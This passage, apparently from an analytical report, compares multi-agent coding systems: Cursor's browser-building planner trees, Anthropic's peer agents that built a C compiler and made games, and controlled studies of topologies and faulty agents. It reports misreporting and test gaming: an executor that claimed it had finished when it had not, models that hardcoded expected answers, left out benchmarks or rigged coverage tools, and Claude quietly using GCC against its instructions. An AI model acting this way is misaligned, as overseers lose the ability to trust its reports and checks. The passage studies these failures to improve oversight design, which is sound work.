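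He then built five multi-agent designs:

| Design | Who held the overall goal | How an agent learned its part |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents, shared file with locks | All of them | It read the file and claimed a task |
| Equal agents, shared file without locks | All of them | It read the file and claimed a task |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner wrote the plan and the executor had to complete it | The executor gave it a task |
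| Continuous executor and workers | The executor | The executor gave it a task |
| Root planner, subplanners and workers | The root planner, with subplanners owning parts | A planner created the task |

### Equal agents, with and without locks

In the first design, each agent checked the shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task. Only one agent could hold the lock at a time, and the others had to wait for it before editing the file.

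The agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, and sometimes edited the file without it. An agent could also fail while holding the lock. Lin found that even when locking worked correctly, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three (one to three, according to his February post). More prompting didn't help. Lin also gave the agents a tool for waiting on one another's work, but they rarely used it.

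He replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, which lets every agent read the file freely but rejects an edit if the file has changed since that agent last read it. Suppose two agents both read version 7 of the task list. The first claims a task and saves version 8. The second then tries to save its claim, but the save fails because it is based on version 7, and the agent has to read the list again. Agents no longer wait for locks, and one that crashes doesn't block the rest.

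This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult work. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for getting a feature working from end to end. They worked for long periods without making progress. If the council's five peers behaved this way, they would all tidy references and correct spelling, and none would write the chapter on legal powers.

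The locking failures came from making many agents wait for one thing, so they are weak evidence about whether agents need a leader. Lin ran into the same problem later in a system that did have leaders. He had added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's code, but hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, so he removed it too.

The avoidance of hard work is a better argument against equal roles because it continued after the locks were gone, but its cause is uncertain. Lin blames the lack of structure, and he also writes that the agents were avoiding conflict with one another. A large change is more likely to conflict with another agent's work, so an agent might choose small tasks even if it were clearly responsible for a large one. Lin doesn't report trying the intermediate fix of keeping the agents equal and telling each one to take responsibility for a hard problem.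 Anthropic has had agents build a compiler without an orchestrator, so equal roles don't always lead to stagnation.

### An executor with too many jobs

Lin's third design gave each agent a fixed role. A planner turned the user's instructions into an approach and a list of deliverables. An executor then took sole charge of the plan and created tasks for the workers. When the executor finished, a separate judge decided whether the work was complete or needed another round.

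This solved many of the coordination problems because workers could concentrate on their own tasks while one agent oversaw the whole project. But it was also rigid, because each round lasted until its slowest worker finished and the planner planned only at the start. Agents that were going in the wrong direction could not change course until the next round.

The fourth design merged the planner into the executor, which now ran continuously. The executor could change its plan at any time and didn't have to write it down, which presumably made the plan harder for a person to inspect. Lin also dropped the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

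The executor then began to sleep at random, stop running agents and do the work itself. It would not create more than a few narrow tasks, and it reported that it had finished when it had not, the error the judge had been there to catch. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once: planning, exploring, researching, creating tasks, checking on workers, reviewing code, editing code, merging the results and deciding when to stop.

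This is a real example of an orchestrator being a single point of failure. It had more to do than it could manage, though nobody had attacked it or given it a bad objective. When it stopped handing out work, the workers had no other source of tasks.

### A tree of planners

Lin kept the fifth design. A root planner is responsible for all of the user's instructions and writes no code. It creates tasks without being told which agent will take them. A planner whose area is big enough to divide creates a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for one part and can divide that part again. Each worker takes a task and completes it on its own copy of the repository, the project's store of code. Workers don't communicate with other agents while they work, and they have no information about the larger system.

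Lin demonstrated a running tree in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the FastRender browser. After nearly 46 hours, the tree had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. One planner was the root, and the others had areas such as parsing stylesheets, which set a page's appearance. The workers had narrower tasks, such as fixing how the code handled one kind of name.

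The system ran for about a week without human intervention and, at its peak, made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. It was this fast partly because Lin let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. When he had required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the system, as many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. For a release, an agent would need to regularly clean up a separate branch.

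At the largest scale, Cursor ran more than one tree of agents. Lin told Willison that his team had split the browser into separate workstreams, with one system per machine, and that about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 on each machine. That implies six or seven root planners, each with its own instructions. Cursor's staff made the first division of the goal, and no single agent was given the whole goal.

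### Who can revise what

A root planner can change any part of the plan that the user's instructions leave open, including which tasks come next and which areas get a subplanner. It learns from the workers what needs changing. When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff that covers what it did, where it departed from the task, and any concerns or findings. The system delivers the handoff to the planner that requested the task, even if that planner had considered its job done, and the planner can then assign more work. Subplanners report upward in the same way.

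Suppose a worker on stylesheets finds that another part of the browser stores colours in an incompatible format. It can't message the agents responsible for that part, but it can describe the problem in its handoff. Its subplanner can then create a task to fix the problem or, if the code is outside the subplanner's area, report the problem to the planner above.

Corrections travel down the tree more slowly. A worker receives no messages while it works, so a planner that revises its plan apparently has to wait for the handoff and then set a new task. Kimi K2.5's published tools also lack a way to message a worker during a task.

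The person who set the goal has even less control during a run. Lin told Willison that after the first instruction there is "no way to steer it" and the only option is to stop it. Cursor therefore had to start another run to revise the goal, although the planners could revise their plans all week.

This made omissions in the instructions damaging. Lin first told the agents to implement the web's official specifications, and they spent a lot of effort on obscure features that few pages use. He told them to build the browser from scratch but didn't list which outside libraries they could use. They brought in Taffy, which calculates page layouts, and QuickJS, which runs JavaScript, the language behind interactive pages. Lin recalled that an agent added QuickJS as a stopgap because other agents were still writing a JavaScript engine. That was reasonable for the agent's own task but worked against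 the project's goal. The instructions for a later run named the forbidden libraries, which fixed the problem.

According to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), agents in the company's product propose a plan and wait for human approval before they begin, because a slightly wrong assumption can grow into a completely wrong solution. This check would help with a misunderstanding that is visible in the plan, but it would probably not have caught QuickJS, which an agent added to get past an obstacle during the work.

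### Countering drift

Lin added the continuous executor and four measures against goal drift. Agents had to rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them, so that old plans didn't pile up. They summarised their work automatically when they ran out of context. Their standing instructions reminded them to reflect and stay aligned, and encouraged them to challenge assumptions and change course at any time.

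The January post describes another method, in which a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. A fresh start discards the conversation in which an agent settled on a narrow approach, but not the code already in the repository. Lin's first simple browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and a fresh agent would have inherited it.

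It isn't clear how much of this the week-long run used. In January, Lin described a working system with a judge and wrote that it still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift. In February, he wrote that he had removed the judge before reaching the final design and credited the handoffs with keeping the system on course, though neither post includes measurements of drift.

### What the evidence supports

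Cursor sells coding agents, and these posts describe its own system. The failures they report are more believable than the successes, since a company has little reason to invent failures. Lin also kept timestamped logs of every message and command, but the posts contain no controlled comparison. The models changed from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and Lin doesn't specify which one ran each design. He also changed the instructions during the project, and he thinks prompts matter more than the models or the software around them. So some of the improvement he attributes to hierarchy may have come from better prompts.

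A controlled test would vary only the coordination. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), for example, compares agents that have no coordination with agents that get warnings about conflicts and agents whose work a planner has scheduled in advance. Cursor's later work with the chip company NVIDIA comes closer to a comparison, but its baseline came from a single agent. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Lin, Modi and colleagues reported that a planner and its workers produced faster chip code than the baseline on 149 of 235 problems. The single agent had optimised its code in PyTorch, while the larger system wrote in lower-level languages over three weeks, so how the agents were organised was only one of the differences.

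The browser drew heavy criticism. Two days after the first post, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either. At the peak rate, the agents made 100 commits in about six minutes, so the browser may have compiled earlier. Still, Cursor had published a broken version without indicating which earlier one worked.

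Replying on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, Lin called the repository a "live incubator" for the agent system, which could leave the code incomplete at times but "does converge", and he merged a newer version that fixed the build. Willison (2026) then built the browser and reported, in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that pages were legible but had obvious display faults. Another commenter, nindalf, objected to the chief executive's claim that the engine was written from scratch, pointing to outside libraries for reading HTML and running JavaScript. Lin accepted that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves and began removing those libraries, but denied that the agents had merely wired other people's code together.

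A self-described browser expert, polyglotfacto, went further, arguing that the design could never lead to a working browser. The loop that redraws the page didn't follow web standards, and the commenter thought humans have to decide the architecture at every level because a judge agent can't replace a human who owns the code. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) partly supports the complaint about quality. The firm, which sells the analysis tool it used, scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change the goal after the run.

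The blogger who had failed to compile Cursor's browser then built a basic one in three days with a single agent. Both browsers were written in Rust, but the blogger's took 20,000 lines, compared with roughly 1.6 million for Cursor's, and used no outside Rust libraries, according to Willison (2026) in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. The project was smaller and a skilled engineer directed the agent, so the comparison is no fairer than Cursor's. But the engineer could correct the agent throughout, which Lin could not do.

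In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software". By then, Cursor had redesigned the system and had both the old and new systems rebuild the database engine SQLite from 835 pages of documentation (*Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, 2026). Every version of the new system passed all the tests, while the old one got stuck in its own merge conflicts, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, though Lin had reported "minimal conflicts" among hundreds of workers in January. The old system already had planners and isolated workers, so that structure was not enough to prevent conflicts between its agents.

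## Anthropic's compiler and game projects, where peers share a repository

Agents working as peers got much further at Anthropic than they had at Cursor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler without an orchestrator. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and this one had to handle C well enough to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

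### How the agents claimed tasks

Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off environment with a copy of the project's repository. A short script started Claude with a prompt and began a new session whenever the last one ended. The prompt contained a description of the problem and instructions to break it into pieces, keep track of the work, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect.

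An agent claimed a task by saving a text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the version-control software, forced the second to choose another. After claiming a task, an agent did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the file.

The agents had no other way to send messages, but they kept progress files and, when stuck on a bug, often kept a running list of failed approaches. Each agent usually took whichever problem seemed most obvious to tackle next.

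Lin's equal agents at Cursor had also used locks, but they all had to wait for one lock on a single file. Carlini's system had one lock per task, so an agent that found a task taken could move on to another. The failing tests may also have kept Carlini's agents away from the small, safe edits that Lin's agents tended to make, since tidying code doesn't make a failing test pass. Neither project tested that explanation.

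Carlini did a little of what an orchestrator would do by giving some agents special jobs, so his agents weren't perfectly equal. One merged duplicate code, and others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, the overall design and the documentation.

### Steering by changing the tests

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. According to the one human-written paragraph in the project's description, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, a person guided some of the work by writing tests for Claude to pass but never debugged with it or gave it feedback on code quality.

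Carlini controlled the agents' goals through shared state. When he added a test, he changed what counted as a fault for every agent that ran it, without needing to know which agent would do the repair. Near the end of the project, for example, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up a system that checked new commits against the existing tests, with stricter enforcement, to keep agents from breaking working code without noticing.

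He also made the tests print only a few lines and put the details in a log, because long output would crowd out other text in an agent's context. Claude can't tell the time and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast mode that ran only a 1% or 10% sample of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it notice when something had stopped working. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

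He could also steer the agents by editing the prompt, because the script reread the prompt file at the start of each session. The project used nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so if all 16 agents ran throughout, the average session lasted less than three hours. An edit to every agent's copy of the prompt could therefore have taken effect within a day. Lin could not steer this way during his browser run.

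### Sixteen agents on the same bug

At first, the work was easy to divide. The test suite had hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could pick a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

The agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel. Building it is one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. The lock files couldn't help much, since the agents could see only one fault to claim. UT Austin's lecture slides use this episode to show that "fix the compiler" is too broad a goal for dividing work between agents.

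Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that already builds the kernel correctly. His test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the fault was somewhere among those files, and the agent could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow the search.

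Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files and Claude's compiler mishandled 20 of them. An agent that tested 50 random files would have about one bad file among them, which it could find in about six more builds by repeatedly halving the set of files. Another agent, testing its own random 50, would probably find a different bad file. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, so the agents needed another technique to find those.

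Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by changing what the test showed each of them. Adding an orchestrator would not have been enough, because it would have received the same single failure as the other agents and had no basis for deciding which files to assign.

### What passed and what didn't

The project cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It could also compile the game Doom.

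Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with none. Its code for an early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors took more than 60 kilobytes, over the 32-kilobyte limit, so Claude used GCC for that stage. Carlini calls this cheating because he had asked for a compiler with no dependencies. Cursor's agents had taken a similar shortcut when they borrowed a JavaScript engine.

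A later version has its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Its documentation lists many more programs the compiler can build. But Claude wrote that documentation, except for one paragraph in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

Outsiders soon found errors that the tests had missed. John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random programs to expose compiler bugs. Regehr (2026) began with a public bug report that Claude's compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. He then ran YARPGen himself and had OpenAI's Codex agent fix each bug he found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more bugs.

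Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, was more pessimistic. He argued in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests and that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond them. Regehr's result is somewhat at odds with this, because a compiler built only around its tests should have needed more than 11 repairs. But Regehr's tools generate only a subset of C, and he expected more bugs outside it.

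The project shows that peer agents can build a compiler, but not that they do it better than a hierarchy. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), agents that delegated to other agents, up to five levels deep, also built a C compiler from an almost empty repository in about 123 hours.

### Swarms that made bad games

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes a project whose goal was much harder to test. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents each had 12 hours to make a text-based, open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and repository.

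The researchers tried three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together, and the second specified the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference. The games ran too fast or too slowly for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

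This is weak evidence that leadership doesn't matter. If every game is bad, comparing them can't reveal much about the prompts. Anthropic also averaged its coordination measures over the three prompts, so those figures don't show whether having a CEO helped the agents work together.

The projects show large differences between models. To add its work to the main version of a project, an agent opens a pull request, which someone then merges or rejects. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarms opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarms opened 980, but both completed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

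Anthropic measured this separation with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a fraction *p* of a file, the other agents wrote 1 − *p*. The score averages that second figure over all the files, giving more weight to those the agent wrote more of:

sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores 0.16 / 1.2, or about 0.13, while an agent that wrote 20% of each of three files scores 0.8. Only Sonnet 5 had both a relatively high score and a high merge rate. A high merge rate can therefore mean that the agents cooperated well or that they avoided one another.

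The agents in these swarms could discuss conflicts on the forum, but communication may not be enough to resolve them. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues gave two agents separate requests that required conflicting edits to the same code, although a careful solution could satisfy both. One Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss, because agents read messages late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. These agents had compatible goals, but in another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had contradictory instructions for one server.

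### Forty-five agents choosing where to look

Peers divided the work more successfully when they didn't depend on one another's code. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were valid and new. The agents built their own tools and began to concentrate on particular kinds of flaw, though no one had assigned them specialities.

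With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Independent agents, each assigned a place to search, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. Much of the swarm's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look. Roughly half of its findings were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within that code.

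Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because the swarm and the independent agents had only 12 findings in common. Most of the swarm's findings were outside that overlap, but the 12 made up more than half of what the independent agents found.

### Why identical peers repeat mistakes

In an early version of the game project, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, under any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

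The clash did little harm and was easy to notice because two branches in a repository can't share a name. The same tendency is more dangerous when agents check each other's work. If one of the council's five peers misreads a table of shop takings, a second agent running the same model may misread it the same way and approve the figure. Their agreement would look like confirmation because no conflict would reveal the error.

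*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the effect for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation, ρ, of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. The standard formula for how many independent estimates *N* correlated ones are worth is:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For 30 copies, this gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent estimates. The copies' answers vary at random around the same wrong answer, so averaging them removes the variation but leaves the error. Different models had a correlation of 0.591, so by the same formula 30 different models would give about 1.7 independent estimates. These were small models doing estimation, and code reviewers could do better or worse. But the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar result, in which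 nine model judges from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

Anthropic expects agents to behave less alike outside the laboratory because they will have different information. Groups can still fail to use that information. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, but Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and other models' groups 17% to 36%.

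GCC was a better safeguard in Carlini's kernel test. Other people had written it, so there was no particular reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as Claude's compiler.

### When a test can stand in for a goal

A test works as a substitute for a goal when it is hard to pass without achieving the goal. Compiler tests can nearly meet this standard because a compiled program either behaves correctly or doesn't, and developers can use GCC to get the right answer for any number of new programs. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) counted 34 serious bugs in Claude's compiler that the original tests had missed. He argues that random testing during development would have caught them. He also speculates that Claude would have produced a more efficient compiler if a test had measured efficiency.

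Adding more tests isn't always enough, because agents can exploit them. Regehr has seen language models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, write the expected answers into a program and rig the tool that measures how much of the code the tests cover. He recommends combining tests so that cheating on one makes another harder to pass. In his own work on program analysis, an agent could easily write a function that was never wrong if it could claim nothing, or one that was very precise if it could make mistakes. Requiring both accuracy and precision made cheating difficult. For the council's report, a test that counts references would need a second test that checks whether each reference supports its claim, and only the clerk should be able to edit either test.

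Some parts of a game are just as easy to test. In *SWE-Game* (2026), automatic checks of game behavior accepted 411 of 452 working features and rejected 705 of 748 defective ones. Anthropic's games didn't run at human speed, one fault that a simple timing test could probably have caught.

Quality is harder to measure. *WebGameBench* (2026) used an automatic evaluator to label games excellent, usable or unusable. In one set of tests, the evaluator agreed with human reviewers only half the time, mainly because it labeled excellent games as only usable. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) relies on human votes from blind comparisons, on the grounds that a game can pass every unit test and still be boring.

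Human votes measure fun better, but using them to steer the agents is much slower. The 80 agents running Opus 4.6 opened more than one pull request a minute, so players couldn't have judged the game after each change. Someone would have to play it periodically and revise the agents' instructions. Anthropic concluded that models making games still need significant human direction.

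## The same tasks run under different topologies

Cursor moved from equal agents to planners and workers, while Anthropic's peer agents built a compiler, but the two companies used different models, prompts and tasks. A controlled experiment gives the same tasks to several topologies and changes as little else as possible. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares five arrangements in this way:

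- A single agent does the whole task.
- Three *independent* agents work without communicating. A final step puts their answers together without comparing them.
- In the *centralised* arrangement, an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and combines their findings.
- In the *decentralised* arrangement, three peers debate over three rounds and try to agree on an answer.
- The *hybrid* arrangement has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also exchange some messages directly.

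The researchers used the same prompts and tools in every arrangement. They also tried to give each one the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and let the single agent take more steps to make up for working alone. Anthropic's comparison for its research system did not control for budget. It is hard to tell how well the researchers' control worked, because they report that multi-agent systems used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

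The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now at least a year old. Running them on four benchmarks in five arrangements made 180 configurations, the number Kim and Liu (2026) gave when they presented the work for Google Research in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. The later version adds two programming benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. These used only eight models each because Anthropic had withdrawn one of its three.

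### Where coordination helped and where it hurt

The table gives the single agent's success rate and each multi-agent arrangement's change relative to it. On Finance Agent, for example, the centralised system raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse companies | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
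| BrowseComp-Plus | Combine facts from many websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| WorkBench | Handle email, calendars and other office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the centralised system did worse than the single agent (27.8% against 34.4%). The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and the margin of error for a single configuration is about 20 percentage points, so small differences on these benchmarks are weak evidence.

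Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator needs all three sets of findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, so the work doesn't split well. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised system assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Only the third agent's job was necessary. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

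Choosing between an orchestrator and peers made little difference to performance on the five benchmarks in the table. The centralised and decentralised systems were never more than about 5 percentage points apart, while both scored more than 25 points above the single agent on one task and more than 20 below it on another. If this holds for larger systems, a developer could choose between the two mainly for goal control while losing little performance.

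The researchers put more weight on a different finding, that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Their statistical model represents it as an interaction between the single agent's success and the number of agents. The interaction is significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after they account for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The single agent's success on its own remains significant, but this mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for several.

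Their model also picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of configurations it was not fitted to. It did worse on newer language models, wrongly predicting that the hybrid system would perform best on BrowseComp-Plus with each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

### What error amplification measures

The researchers define two measures of error amplification. The task-level one compares failure rates:

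*A* = *E*(multi-agent) / *E*(single agent)

Here *E* is the share of tasks a system fails. In the overall averages, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so *A* is about 1.18.

The other measure gives much larger numbers. It uses the tokens in the agents' working records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with the single agent set at 1.

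| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Hybrid | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification in the working records | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Average turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 44.3 | 27.7 |

The single agent already failed more than half the tasks, so a value of 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks. The definition also fits independent agents poorly. They don't coordinate, and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them, yet they have the highest value, which seems to reflect mistakes that nobody checked.

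An orchestrator can catch such mistakes because the subagents' work passes through it before reaching the user. Suppose two of the council's agents report on the same town, and one says takings rose by 8% while the other says they fell by 3%. An orchestrator that compares the two reports can ask for the source of each figure. In the independent arrangement, both figures go into the final report. Peers can also catch the conflict if they read each other's findings.

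The error rates fit this explanation. Agents left out facts, constraints or other things they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in the independent arrangement, 11.2% in the decentralised one and 8.3% in the centralised one. Contradictions fell in the same order. The hybrid system had more coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who had which task, than the centralised system. These failures were involved in 12.4% of the hybrid system's errors or attempts, compared with 1.8% for the centralised system.

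These results support having some form of checking more than they support having an orchestrator. The researchers deliberately left even a majority vote out of the independent arrangement, which partly explains its poor results. The centralised system amplified errors less than the decentralised one but succeeded slightly less often on average. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination (p = 0.66).

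An orchestrator can also discard correct work. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in which at least one agent had the right answer 95.5% of the time but the orchestrated system answered correctly only 87.4% of the time. No orchestrator could be expected to close the whole gap, because the questions are multiple choice and some of the agents' right answers were probably lucky guesses.

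### A faulty worker under a sound judge

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted errors in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent keeps doing its job but makes mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each one. The other agents don't know that one of them is faulty.

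The researchers compared three structures, each represented by two existing systems, on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging which of two answers is better. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long superseded. The losses are in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Structure | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | Programmer | Tester | 23.7 |
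| Flat: agents talk in both directions | Assistant or programmer | User or assistant | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: a higher-level agent oversees others | Debater or problem solver | Judge or critic | 5.5 |

In all six systems, the faulty agent was one that did the work, not one that assigned or judged it. The 5.5-point loss therefore shows how well a hierarchy copes with a faulty subordinate, but not whether the agent at the top is a single point of failure.

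Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the higher-level agent seeing several answers to the same question, a protection that many orchestrators lack. In one of the systems, two debaters argue over a problem and a judge decides between them. The council's orchestrator avoids duplicate work by giving each subagent a different topic, so if the subagent working on shop takings is wrong, there is no second answer to reveal the error.

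Each structure was represented by only two systems, so other differences between the systems could explain part of the ranking. But the hierarchy also lost least with another model, Llama 3.1 70B. When AutoTransform made an agent faulty, the hierarchical system lost 9.2 points, the flat one 37.8 and the linear one 61.9. With AutoInject, the hierarchical system again lost least, but the flat system lost more than the linear one.

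Changing the agents' instructions closed much of the gap without changing the structure. In a programming system with a linear structure, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent that it could challenge the messages it received raised the score to 70.7, and adding an inspector that checked all messages raised it to 75.0. Checking can still fail. In one example, a comment in faulty code falsely marked the bug as fixed, which could mislead all six systems into accepting the code.

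### Faults in the agent at the top

A manager agent failed in practice in Anthropic's Project Vend, where it supervised an AI shopkeeper. Experiments on faulty managers are fewer and smaller than those on faulty workers.

Huang and colleagues compared programming scores when the faulty agent held different roles. In MetaGPT, the simulated software firm, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. In Camel, which has two agents, it was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. On a test of 164 problems, these gaps amount to seven or eight problems. The agent following instructions had trouble recognising bad ones because its role was to carry them out.

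They also put faults in two agents at once in AgentVerse, one of the hierarchical systems, on 50 arithmetic questions:

| Faulty agents | Correct with AutoInject | Correct with AutoTransform |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 10 | 8 |
| Solver and critic | 7 | 7 |
| Solver and planner | 6 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that faulty planners do the most damage, but the planner was never the only faulty agent in their tests. With AutoInject, the results for a faulty critic and a faulty planner differ by only one question. The AutoTransform result is more convincing, and it makes sense that a planner told to make subtle mistakes would do more harm than one whose messages have a few corrupted lines.

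*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) sorts the failures of four systems, all with GPT-4o as orchestrator, into bad planning by the orchestrator and bad tool use by the agents below it. The orchestrator accounted for as much as 79.0% of failures, in a system that retrieves documents, and the other agents never accounted for more than 36.2%. These figures show where failures started, but the orchestrator's large share partly reflects how the researchers drew the categories, because an orchestrator makes most of the planning decisions.

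*Agents that Matter* (2026) removes agents one at a time from centralised, hybrid, decentralised and independent systems, on some of the same benchmarks as the scaling study. Systems with an orchestrator were particularly sensitive to removal, which sometimes raised success and sometimes lowered it. Removing the highest-ranked agent from the centralised system raised success on WorkBench by 14.7 points, while success on PlanCraft fell steadily as more agents were removed. When the researchers replaced the agents' models instead, performance held up longer if the orchestrator kept its original model.

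That last result suggests that an orchestrator needs a good model more than its subagents do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports results that suggest the opposite. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano subagents answered 19% of questions correctly, and GPT-5 nano directing GPT-5 subagents answered 21%. Pairs of Claude and Gemini models also did better with the stronger model as the subagent, by 5 points each. These are small differences on 100 questions, and web search may be a task where a mediocre plan is good enough if the searchers are skilled. Neither study settles which role matters more in general.

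A system can recover more easily from losing its orchestrator than from having a bad one. *PANDA* (2026) describes a design in which another agent keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of the task's state. If the orchestrator crashes, that agent detects the crash and restarts the task from the checkpoint under a new orchestrator. But if the first orchestrator had misread the council's request before the checkpoint was saved, its replacement could inherit the misreading along with the plan.

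### Agents that choose their own roles

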